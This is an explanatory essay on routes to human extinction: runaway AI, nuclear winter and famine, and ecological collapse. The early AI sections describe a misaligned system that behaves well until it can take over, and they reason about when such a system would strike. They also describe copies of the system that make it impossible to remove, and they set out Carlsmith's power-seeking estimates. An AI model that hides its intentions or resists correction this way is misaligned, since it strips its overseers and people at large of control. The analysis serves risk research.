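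That response would have to keep up with the technology. If a government takes two years to pass a law after an incident, developers working at twice the old pace will have made four years' worth of progress by then. Precautions may also cost money or make a system less useful, so a careful company can lose ground to a reckless one. Even if every company were careful, a dangerous system might give them no warning.

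Such a system could behave well until it was strong enough to take over. Suppose it would have a 10% chance of succeeding now and a 90% chance in two years. If the delay did not matter to it, it would do better to wait unless people had more than an 89% chance of discovering and correcting it in the meantime. Its takeover would then look sudden even if its capabilities had grown gradually. If developers planned to replace the system within months, it would have a reason to act early, when it would probably fail. Frequent replacement might therefore lead to more small takeover attempts and give people more warning.

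People might also detect a dangerous system but be unable to remove it. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI with so many back-up copies that destroying them all would mean shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. Governments might then agree to share power with it. Carlsmith doubts that this arrangement would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to increase its power.

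### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith estimated probabilities for the steps in this argument in a report released in April 2021. His estimates are dated, but they show how the steps combine. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy and hacking. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would affect those plans. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

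| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people are still tempted to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
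| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate was thus about 14% for high-impact power-seeking and about 5% for existential catastrophe. The second outcome is far more severe than the first. The trillion dollars of damage in the table is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and one estimate he cites puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. An AI could do many times the damage in the table without coming close to disempowering humanity.

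In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Treating the premises about feasibility and incentives as certain and keeping his other original figures also gives about 10%. This update is rough because faster progress would also affect the chances of making AI safe and of correcting it in time.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever he had been thinking about. The method also has biases. People are reluctant to assign probabilities close to 100%, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the product. They may also underestimate how much the truth of one premise should raise their confidence in the next.

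He regarded the product as a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI, because one could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive. He also worried that the estimate might be too high, because detailed visions of the future generally turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with already shared his concern.

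### From disempowerment to extinction

Carlsmith's calculation estimates the probability of permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Estimating the probability of extinction requires multiplying his result by the chance that disempowerment leads to everyone's death. No experiment provides a value for that chance, but a hypothetical 50% would reduce his original estimate of 5.1% to about 2.6%, and a hypothetical 10% would reduce it to about 0.5%.

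Carlsmith notes that violence could be useful to an AI if people threatened its plans or competed with it for resources. After a takeover, however, most people would pose little threat to it. The AI would need to disable armies, governments and the engineers who could build a rival system. It would have much less reason to pursue fishing families on a remote island, unless it judged that their descendants might rebuild an industrial society.

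A runaway AGI might also kill people by using their environment for something else. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, compares this with the way humans have wiped out other species without malice, because it was convenient. This mechanism better answers the objection that remote populations would survive. An AI that took over most of the world's farmland would starve billions but leave many isolated communities alive. If it altered the air or the climate enough, it could kill those communities too, without locating them. Changing the air or climate that much would require industry on a planetary scale and a goal that kept the AI expanding after it was secure.

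The AI would also need to survive without us. Human workers run power stations, repair data centres and make chips, so a system that killed them too early would soon stop working. The research organisation RAND lists the ability to operate without human maintainers as one of four requirements for an AI to cause extinction. Until robots could do this work, a takeover would probably leave large numbers of people alive, some of them doing jobs the AI depended on.

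Partial success in alignment could save lives even if people lost control. Carlsmith raises the possibility that developers might remove a system's tendency to harm people directly but not its tendency to gain power. Keeping humans alive would take a small share of the resources of a civilization with advanced machines, so even a weak concern for their survival might be enough. But a system with no such concern would have no reason to leave them that share if it could use it.

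Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone who argues that a threat would cause human extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Nobody has yet given a detailed explanation for runaway AGI that outsiders can test. The first steps of the argument rest on measurements and incidents, but the last step, as in Tegmark's "conquerors" scenario, depends on an assumption about how much intelligence can achieve.

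### Losing influence gradually

People could lose power even if no AI seizes it and each system does exactly what its owner asked. Companies may hand decisions to AI because it makes better ones, and governments may do the same to keep up with their rivals. Grey and Segerie describe several ways this could weaken human control. Power may become concentrated in a few organisations, people may lose their economic role, and skills may decay because machines do the work.

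People have much of their influence because they are useful. States need workers who pay taxes and soldiers who obey orders, and companies need employees and customers. If machines supplied the labour, the defence and most of the demand, institutions could keep running while giving less attention to what people needed. Elections and courts might continue, but elected officials might be unable to understand or reverse important decisions.

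People can delegate decisions to an AI system without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and the institutions to change the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when none of these offers a realistic way back. For example, a city that lets a system direct its traffic has only delegated a task if human controllers can take over again within a week. But its formal right to switch the system off is of little practical use if nobody remembers how to do the job and the city cannot feed itself without the system.

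People would have more time to react to a gradual loss of control than to a sudden takeover, but perhaps less reason to. Each transfer of control might bring lower prices or better medical care, and no single one might seem worth resisting. A country that refused to delegate could also fall behind economically or militarily. An early agreement among the major powers would help, but they would have to reach it while the benefits of delegating were obvious and the danger was still disputed.

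The path from gradual disempowerment to extinction is even less certain. People might live comfortably for thousands of years without any influence over their future. They might also die out slowly if automated industries outbid them for land and energy, or if birth rates stayed very low and no institution had a reason to respond. Gradual disempowerment matters mainly because it could permanently remove people's ability to correct later mistakes, including fatal ones.

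### Dangerous knowledge in human hands

Even an AI that remained obedient could help people destroy themselves. Nielsen argues that deep knowledge of nature can nearly always be used for both good and harm. Someone who understands how to stop a virus from spreading also understands a good deal about how to make it spread. An AI that accelerated science would therefore uncover new dangers along with new medicines, however well aligned it was.

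Nielsen illustrates the problem with Castle Bravo, a 1954 American thermonuclear bomb test. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. Eight years earlier, physicists had investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth, and had correctly concluded that it could not. Nielsen worries that faster discovery would bring more questions of this kind, and that a wrong answer to one of them might be fatal.

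His worst case is a "recipe for ruin", a simple and cheap technology that could end humanity. The risk would depend heavily on how many people could use it. If each person with access had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance that somebody would do so that year would be 0.001% with ten people and about 63% with a million. Nuclear weapons have stayed near the low end of this range partly because a few states control most of the material needed to make them.

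Nielsen doubts that safeguards built into AI would be enough. People can retrain freely available models to remove restrictions, and military organisations or companies may have reasons to build unrestricted ones. He compares the problem with fire, which societies manage through safer materials, alarms and building codes rather than by trying to make matches that cannot burn houses. The United States spent more than $300 billion a year on these measures as of 2014. Such defences spread only as fast as institutions adopt them, while a new danger can spread as fast as the knowledge of how to produce it.

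Nielsen treats takeover as a special case, in which superintelligence is itself the recipe for ruin. The distinction still matters for prevention, because reliable control over AI would stop a takeover but would not stop a person from using the AI to obtain a weapon. The argument also has a large gap, since nobody knows whether a cheap technology that could kill everyone exists. Nielsen thinks it very likely does, but acknowledges that people's intuitions differ greatly with their backgrounds. AI could also speed up defensive research, and even a terrible weapon might leave survivors whom its user could not find.

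### An opponent that can adapt

A hostile AI could look for those survivors, trace their supplies, and adapt its methods when they changed theirs. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore classify it separately.

The usual means of restraining an enemy might also fail. Carlsmith observes that an AI might have no fixed location to retaliate against, so the threat that deters a nuclear state might not deter it. It could keep backup copies, and diseases would not affect it. People would have some advantages too, mainly that the world's infrastructure suits human bodies. An AI that still relied on ordinary power stations and chip factories would have to defend places that people knew how to reach and break.

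If it overcame that weakness, spreading survivors across the planet would protect them much less than it does against other disasters. Suppose there are 100 refuges, each with an independent 10% chance of surviving a passive disaster. The chance that they all fail is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Now suppose a hostile AI has a 50% chance of discovering a method that finds and destroys any refuge people can build. The chance that they all fail is then at least 50%. Building another 100 refuges would cut the risk from the passive disaster to less than one in a billion, but the risk from the AI would still be at least 50%.

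## How nuclear war could end humanity, and why it might not

A nuclear war would kill people first through heat, blast and radiation, and then perhaps many more through hunger. Smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the planet enough to ruin harvests for years, even in countries far from any target. In the most severe detailed estimate, famine kills more than five billion people. Over a billion would still be alive, so human extinction would depend on what happened to the survivors.

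### Warheads and launches

At the start of 2026, nine countries held about 12,187 nuclear warheads, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a count made for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). An estimated 9,745 of the warheads were available for military use, and 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

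The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at more than 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today. It is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 in 2025. New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

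A government might deliberately start a nuclear war to disarm an enemy or avoid losing a conventional war. A technical fault or a disobedient crew might cause a launch that no leader wanted. Leaders might also mistake a false alarm for a real attack and retaliate. Keeping missiles on high alert makes false alarms more dangerous, because leaders who fear losing the missiles on the ground have only minutes to check a warning.

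*Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites two published estimates of the annual chance of inadvertent nuclear war, one of 1% and one of 0.3% to 3%. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such war in fifty years would be about 39% under the first estimate and 14% to 78% under the second. No such war has happened, so nobody can test these figures directly. An accidental war might stop after a few explosions, though nobody knows how reliably governments could limit one.

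### Blast, fire and fallout

The heat of a nuclear explosion burns people and ignites materials kilometres away. The blast wave that follows knocks down buildings. It can blow out some of the flames, but it also starts new fires and leaves rubble that may smoulder and flare up later. An explosion at or near the ground also lifts pulverised debris, the most radioactive of which falls nearby within about a day. Finer particles travel around the world.

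These effects would be horrific but would not come close to killing everyone. In the largest war that famine researchers have modelled in detail, 4,400 weapons explode over cities and kill 360 million people directly. That is 4.5% of eight billion, less than half the 10% that defines a global catastrophe. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist who has studied the subject since the 1980s, estimates that fallout would kill about a tenth as many people as the explosions, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), an announcement of his Stanford University lecture. He thinks environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, a toll "approaching the population of the planet".

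### Soot above the rain

The danger to distant countries comes from black carbon, the soot in smoke. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes soot out within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 12 kilometres up, has almost no rain, so soot there can last for years. The soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which rises and carries it higher. Winds then spread it around the planet, and the surface becomes darker and colder.

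Forest fires have shown that smoke can rise in this way. Fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 produced 0.3 to 1 million tonnes of smoke, which sunlight heated and lifted high into the stratosphere. Only 6,000 to 20,000 tonnes of that smoke was soot. The smallest war in most climate studies puts 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, at least 250 times as much, so the fires are weak evidence for how much soot a war would send up.

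The largest war in these studies produces 150 million tonnes of soot. In simulations described by Eos, a science magazine, global temperatures fell to nearly 10°C below normal after two or three years. By comparison, the world was about 5°C cooler than today during the last ice age. Sunlight at the surface fell by about 75% in the simulations, and precipitation by about 58%.

Soot and nitrogen oxides would also damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. Famine could kill far more people, but stronger ultraviolet radiation could also harm crops and marine life, an effect the famine models don't include.

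### From cold to famine

In 2022, the climate scientist Lili Xia of Rutgers University and nine colleagues calculated how much food people would have after nuclear wars that produced six different amounts of soot. They used a climate model to simulate temperature, rainfall and sunlight after each war, then fed the results into models of crops and ocean fisheries. The crop model covered maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and the team assumed that other crops would decline by the same proportion. They then added up the calories available in each country in the second year after the war, assuming that by then people had eaten all the stored food and countries had stopped trading food.

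The yields in the table are in kilotons. A kiloton is the explosive energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT. The first five wars are between India and Pakistan. In the last war, the targets are in the United States, Russia, China, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
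|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, average temperatures over farmland fall by as much as 14.8°C, and crops yield about 90% fewer calories in the third and fourth years. The last column assumes that each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as possible and nothing to the rest. Xia's team used the 2010 population, which was 6.7 billion in the countries studied, so almost 1.4 billion people would have enough food under this assumption. Even if all 360 million people killed directly by the war were among them, about a billion would remain.

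The number of people who starved would depend heavily on how food was shared. With 47 million tonnes of soot, everybody could eat if people consumed the crops now grown for animals, wasted nothing at home and distributed food equally across the world. Without trade, 2.5 billion would starve. With 150 million tonnes, the average person's food supply would fall from 2,855 kilocalories a day to about 650, which is too little to keep even a resting person alive. Everyone would then starve if food were shared equally, and some people would survive only because others went without.

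The calculation leaves out many things that would make the famine worse, including shortages of fuel and fertilizer, radioactive contamination, killing frosts and the loss of pollinators. It also leaves out ways people could adapt, such as switching to hardier crops, farming seaweed or growing edible microbes on natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* concludes that adequate diets from such foods appear technically achievable, even in the most extreme food catastrophes. That result assumes that people have prepared and factories and governments still work well enough to expand production quickly.

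### The dispute over the fires

All these results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. Toon and the climate scientist Alan Robock, both members of Xia's team, are among the researchers who expect burning cities to form firestorms. In a firestorm, many fires merge and hot air rises in one powerful column, which can carry soot very high. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, think firestorms are unlikely in at least some of these cities.

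Two research groups have reached opposite conclusions about a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) traces the disagreement to the kind of fire each group expects and the soot it puts into its climate models. Robock, Toon and their colleagues start with 5 million tonnes of soot already high in the atmosphere. The Los Alamos group, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues, simulated the fireball and the spreading fire in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). Their simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where weather soon removes it, and none of the simulations led to a nuclear winter.

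Reisner and colleagues also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed roughly 9 to 13 kilometres up, and got results similar to the earlier studies. The two groups therefore largely agree about what soot would do once it was high enough, but disagree about whether the fires would lift it there.

Robock, Toon and their colleague Charles Bardeen objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, and that it ended too soon. It also left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into clouds, which would help smoke rise. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos group presented new simulations with a range of fuel loads and argued that its winds were below the threshold for a firestorm. It defended the short simulation by arguing that most of the soot that could rise high enough would do so early. The group agreed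 that the effect of clouds needed more research and that its fires had not formed a firestorm, but argued that a firestorm was unlikely in the dense, mostly concrete cities of India and Pakistan.

Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another weapons laboratory, then modelled the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). According to ZME Science, they found that fires in dense urban areas could cool the planet by 1 to 1.5°C, while fires in suburbs would have little or no effect. So the amount of burnable material per square kilometre may matter as much as the number of weapons.

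The historian Andrew Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that institutional interests help to explain the disagreement. If a successful first strike would starve the country that launched it, threatening one makes little sense, and the weapons laboratories benefit from a military strategy that includes that option. This interest is a good reason to examine the laboratories' assumptions closely, but it does not show that their fire simulations are wrong. Livermore, itself a weapons laboratory, found substantial cooling from fires in dense cities, which does not fit neatly with Ross's division between civilian and weapons scientists.

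In 2021 Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, for an independent assessment. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews existing evidence without new modelling, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. It traces the effects of nuclear war from weapons to fires, the atmosphere, climate, ecosystems and society, and finds that uncertainty builds up at every step. The uncertainty is greatest about the fires and about how ecosystems and societies would respond. Researchers do not know, for instance, how well rubble burns or how much modern firefighters could do after an attack. Toon points out that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings.

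The committee did not choose between the rival groups. It proposed scenarios for future modelling that ranged from a single explosion to a war with 2,000 warheads, and recommended including targets outside cities. In the largest war in the famine study, more than 4,000 weapons explode, all of them over urban areas. That war is possible with present stockpiles, but a more typical plan of attack might produce much less soot.

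The National Academies also recommended that several groups run their models on the same scenarios, so researchers could see where the results differ. Toon says no federal agency has set up a research programme in response. According to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a United Nations panel was still preparing its own assessment in November 2026, which Ross expects in 2027.

If the Los Alamos group is right about India and Pakistan, a war between them would kill tens of millions of people without cooling the climate enough to cause a worldwide famine. The result is much less informative about a war between the United States and Russia, because the largest war in the famine study has nearly 300 times the total explosive power of the one Los Alamos simulated, and its targets include very different cities. If Robock and Toon are right, such a war would kill more than five billion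 people rather than hundreds of millions. In the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, the dispute is mainly about whether the disaster becomes global, which is a separate question from whether a global disaster would reach the last survivors.

### Who would survive

Most survivors would probably be in the Southern Hemisphere, where no country has nuclear weapons, less soot would arrive, and the oceans would moderate the cold. In the largest war that Xia's team modelled, the food supply in the United States, Russia and China falls by about 99% or more in the second year. Australia does far better because wheat would supply almost half of its calories once trade stopped, and its simulated wheat harvest changes little or improves. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries.

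Boyd and Wilson looked for island nations that could feed themselves through a severe nuclear winter and then help rebuild a complex civilization. They judged that Australia, New Zealand and Iceland had the best prospects, according to *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026). The Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could grow plenty of food but lack the manufacturing to sustain an industrial society. For catastrophes that block sunlight, Jehn and colleagues made their own ranking, with Australia first, followed by Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand. They based it on how often the literature links each country to features such as good farmland and isolation, and describe the result as illustrative.

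None of these places is safe. Australia might be a target because it is an American ally, and hungry people from other countries would try to reach it. New Zealand has little heavy industry, and remote islands generally struggle to replace imported fuel and medicines. According to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a severe nuclear winter could cool New Zealand by up to 5°C, and estimated crop yield losses range from 8% to 61% across different war scenarios.

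Extinction would require much more than hardship in these places. New Zealand has about five million people. If only one in a hundred survived, about 50,000 people would remain. Estimates of the smallest population that can sustain itself go up to 40,000. The survivors would be on two large neighbouring islands, where they could reach one another. The worst modelled famine also leaves many survivors elsewhere. India, for example, keeps about a third of its food supply.

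*Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* reports a common objection to refuges, that most catastrophes are either too small for refuges to matter or too large for them to work. Nuclear winter may be an exception, because it could starve most of humanity while leaving some land productive. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) consider refuges that do not depend on the Earth's surface and would therefore have to produce their own food and deal with their own waste. Such a refuge could protect people even if the models of southern farming proved too optimistic.

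Survivors would have a reasonable chance of rebuilding. The oceans could stay cool for decades, but most of the soot would clear within about 10 to 15 years, and harvests could then recover where people still had seeds, tools and animals. Rebuilding industry would be harder. Australia would have coal, gas and farmland to start with, but its factories depend on parts and materials from abroad. A country that lost its skilled workers during the famine might also take generations to replace them.

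### How extinction could still follow

In the best argument that nuclear war could end the species, the war is the first of several disasters, each of which makes the next more likely or more deadly. In NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* (2026), the political scientist Nick Ritchie describes how tightly modern societies link food, water, energy, finance and government. A nuclear war could break several of these systems at once and overwhelm governments when people needed them most. Deeper frost might even reach buried water pipes and damage most drinking water systems north of 25° latitude.

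Hungry states might then fight over the places that still had food. If the war had used 4,400 of today's 9,745 available warheads, more than 5,000 would be left, minus any that enemy attacks had destroyed. Epidemics could spread through malnourished populations that no longer made vaccines, and stocks of medicine and spare parts would run out. The cold could also outlast the soot. The National Academies raise the possibility that expanding ice would reflect enough sunlight to cause long-lasting ice age conditions. If a huge volcanic eruption or an engineered disease came next, it would strike a much smaller population with few reserves.

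Each of these steps is plausible, and they are linked, because the same collapse would leave people more vulnerable to all the later dangers. But together they would have to be extraordinarily destructive to kill everyone. Suppose war and famine killed 80% of eight billion people, leaving 1.6 billion. A pandemic that killed 99% of them would leave 16 million. A second disaster as deadly as the pandemic would leave 160,000, and a third such disaster would leave 1,600, below the 5,000 that the 2022 forecasting tournament counted as extinction. The disasters would also have to come close together, because a population that grows by 1% a year increases tenfold in about 230 years.

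Humanity could also die out slowly, without such enormous blows, if isolated communities failed one by one because they were too small or too poor to survive a bad decade. For this to be likely, communities would have to fail in Australia, New Zealand and South America alike, and no successful community could spread into the empty land. Nobody has yet convincingly explained why that would happen, and people with stone tools lived through the last ice age. Extinction this way is possible, but much less likely than a war that kills billions.

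### A danger that already exists

A runaway AGI would need abilities that no AI system has yet demonstrated, whereas the warheads and missiles for a nuclear war are already in place, and a government could start one today. But governments also have familiar ways to reduce the danger. They could take missiles off high alert or dismantle more warheads, and aiming fewer weapons at cities would mean less soot even if deterrence failed.

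Most of the damage would come early. In the models, temperatures over farmland reach their lowest point within a year or two, and conditions then improve slowly. A country could prepare by storing enough food for the first years and keeping seeds for crops that grow in the cold. Few people have prepared on the necessary scale, but the size of the task can at least be estimated.

After a nuclear war, nothing would hunt down the survivors, unless an AI had launched the weapons as part of a larger plan. Enemy states might keep attacking one another, but each additional refuge would still improve humanity's chances of survival.

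## How ecological collapse could end humanity, and why it might not

Ecological collapse could kill people directly, through heat that the human body cannot tolerate or the loss of too much farmland and too many fisheries. It could also kill indirectly, if shortages that people might otherwise have survived led to migration, war and the failure of states, which would then make the shortages worse. Nobody has shown how the direct effects could kill everyone, so most of the argument about extinction concerns the indirect effects, which are harder to study because they depend on how people and governments behave under strain.

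People feared ecological collapse before climate change became a political issue. In 1962 the marine biologist Rachel Carson called contamination of the environment, along with nuclear war, the central problem of the age. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, cite earlier books that linked soil erosion and pollution to the end of civilization.

Much of the recent debate starts from two works by Luke Kemp of the University of Cambridge. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) called for research into the worst outcomes of climate change. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023), Kemp asked whether climate change and other ecological damage could kill everyone. He answered that nobody knows, and that the same is true of every other suspected cause of extinction.

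### How hot the world could become

In October 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) projected 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected the same 2.8°C under current policies and a lower 2.3 to 2.5°C under pledges.

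UNEP now considers it unavoidable that warming will pass 1.5°C, the lower of the two limits in the Paris climate agreement. In its most hopeful scenario, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and then declines. This would require countries to cut emissions by 45% by 2035, but their pledges amount to cuts of 11 to 15%.

Warming could be much higher than UNEP's figure of 2.8°C, because scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. Their best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 3°C. Kemp and colleagues give an 18% chance that the response exceeds 4.5°C. That seems high, since the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives at least a 90% chance that it lies between 2 and 5°C, but nobody has ruled out a response above 4.5°C. With a response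 of 4.5°C, simple scaling would raise UNEP's figure to 4.2°C, although the oceans would delay part of the extra warming until after 2100.

Tipping points add to the uncertainty. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change in one part of the climate system keeps itself going. Kemp cites an assessment of 16 parts with tipping points, which found that six would probably tip at 1.5 to 2°C of warming, including the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica. Tipping one part can make another more likely to tip. Thawing permafrost, for instance, releases greenhouse gases that warm the rest of the planet.

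Most of these changes would be disastrous but would not threaten the survival of the species. At 6 to 9°C of warming, the East Antarctic ice sheet could begin an irreversible loss that would raise the sea by more than 40 metres. This would flood many of the world's largest cities, but slowly enough for people to move inland.

The most alarming possibility is the loss of the low clouds that shade much of the ocean. In one simple model, these clouds break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, and the planet warms by a further 8°C. The air held 423 parts per million in 2025, so emissions would have to stay very high for a long time to reach that point. An even worse outcome, in which the oceans boil away as they may have on Venus, looks close to impossible, barring deliberate heating with powerful industrial greenhouse gases. The IPCC gave it virtually no chance in 2009.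 Kemp thinks later models make that verdict a little less certain, but still considers the end of all life far less likely than the end of humanity.

### What planetary boundaries measure

Climate is one of nine processes that scientists track in the planetary boundaries framework. For each process they set a boundary, a level of human pressure beyond which the risk of destabilising the systems that support life grows. According to the Potsdam Institute's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), people have crossed seven of the nine boundaries.

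The seven broken planetary boundaries cover climate change, the loss of living nature, land use, fresh water, the flow of nutrients such as nitrogen, synthetic pollution and ocean acidity, which joined the list in 2025. The other two, damage to the ozone layer and particles in the air, are the only ones that have improved over the past decade, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026).

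Seven of the nine planetary boundaries have been crossed, but none of the nine is an extinction threshold. Scientists measure each process with one or more indicators and divide the scale into a safe zone, a zone of increasing risk and a high-risk zone. For carbon dioxide, the high-risk zone begins at 450 parts per million, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries breached as oceans cross dangerous threshold*. The framework does not imply that people would start dying just above that level, or that crossing the last two boundaries would end humanity. Eight billion people are alive even though four of the seven are already in the high-risk zone, including living nature and synthetic pollution, according to Sangomla (2026) in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*.

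Biodiversity loss is the boundary people most readily connect with human extinction. Farming depends on pollinators, healthy soil and predators that eat pests. In his review of extinction risks, ÓhÉigeartaigh expected serious harm from losing them but found no clear path to human extinction. He cited Kareiva and Carranza, who argued in 2018 that civilization would survive barring something as unlikely as the loss of 90% of biodiversity. Even if civilization did collapse, humans could survive as a species.

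### Heat and hunger

People cool themselves mainly by sweating. When the air is hot and humid enough, sweat evaporates too slowly to cool the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade can overheat and die. Air conditioning helps only while the power is on. Kemp and colleagues give the example of a cyclone that destroys a region's power lines just before a deadly heatwave.

The IPCC has found that by 2100 extreme heat and humidity could expose 50 to 75% of the world's population to life-threatening conditions. Many of those people would survive by finding shelter or moving. Even at 75%, a quarter of humanity, or about two billion people at today's population, would not be exposed.

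Their own analysis uses average annual temperature. Only 0.8% of the world's land, mostly in the Sahara and along the Gulf coast, now averages more than 29°C, and about 30 million people live there. By 2070, about two billion people would live in such heat in a scenario with fairly high emissions and rapid population growth. That scenario reaches 2.8°C of warming around 2070, some thirty years before UNEP expects it under current policies. The 30 million people already living in such heat show that it can be endured, at least with imported food and enough money.

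Hunger could kill people over a much wider area. At 2°C of warming, the four leading maize regions have a 7% chance each year of losing more than a tenth of their harvest. At 4°C, the chance is 86%. Losses on that scale would raise food prices everywhere, and the poorest people would starve first. But these losses are far smaller than those in a severe nuclear winter, which many people would survive. Warming would last much longer than a nuclear winter, but farmers would have decades to change what they grew and where.

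Kemp uses different evidence, the mass extinctions in the fossil record. Climate change played a part in all five. One study he cites found that warming of 5.2°C would probably cause another. A second study expressed the threshold as an amount of carbon, which most IPCC scenarios exceed by the end of the century. He therefore sees some merit in the writer Mark Lynas's view that warming of 5 to 6°C or more could lead to human extinction.

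The fossil record shows that a mass extinction kills most species, typically more than three quarters, but it provides little evidence about whether a species that farms, stores food and lives in almost every climate would die out. The carbon threshold is also so uncertain that people may already have crossed it. If so, eight billion people can live past the threshold, at least for a while.

### Damage that spreads through societies

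Kemp and colleagues expect famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases carried by insects and other animals to cause most of the deaths. They are more concerned with the links between these than with any one of them. Suppose drought ruins harvests on two continents in the same year. Exporting countries keep their grain at home, prices rise, and a weak government that cannot feed its cities falls. Its people flee to neighbours who are also short of food, and the fighting that follows keeps farmers from planting, so the famine continues even if the drought ends.

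The evidence for such chains is uneven. Researchers have found that climate change can worsen conflict where governments are weak or ethnic groups are already divided, but they do not know whether this would hold at temperatures nobody has experienced. One team used 41 studies to map the connections between climate, hunger, violence and population loss. The map shows that the links exist but gives little indication of how often a whole chain would occur.

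Kemp and colleagues also compared a map of future heat with a map of today's unstable states and found a striking overlap. They marked the capitals of nuclear-armed states and the laboratories that handle the deadliest germs, to show where political breakdown could lead to a worse disaster. They admit that the comparison is rough, because it combines political data from 2021 with climate projections for 2070.

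Some historical evidence supports the idea that a society's condition matters as much as the weather. Kemp describes how the Mayan city-state of Caracol came through one drought with few signs of trouble but fell into a lasting crisis during a later one of similar severity, when war and inequality had already divided it.

He then imagines how the last human might die. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C, partly because AI has driven up the demand for energy. After a huge hurricane strikes New York, NATO begins spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. This cools the planet but worsens international tensions, and a nuclear war follows. The war stops the spraying, so once the nuclear winter clears, the warming that the particles had hidden arrives quickly, within decades. A few billion people survive, but the oceans they fish are depleted. New diseases spread from animals,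 and a modified smallpox virus escapes from an abandoned laboratory. The survivors cannot rebuild industry because earlier generations used up the easily reached fossil fuels. The last human, a Māori woman, dies near Dunedin in New Zealand.

Kemp offers the story as speculation, and it makes his main point well. No single event in it kills everyone, and he thinks a more equal and cooperative world might have survived the same climate. The ending is weak because Kemp does not explain why every community would fail. Disease, hunger and the failure to rebuild would kill a great many of the few billion survivors, but Dunedin is in the cool south of New Zealand, where a few degrees of warming would not by themselves make life impossible. People also lived in the country for centuries without fossil fuels.

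### Whether researchers neglect the worst cases

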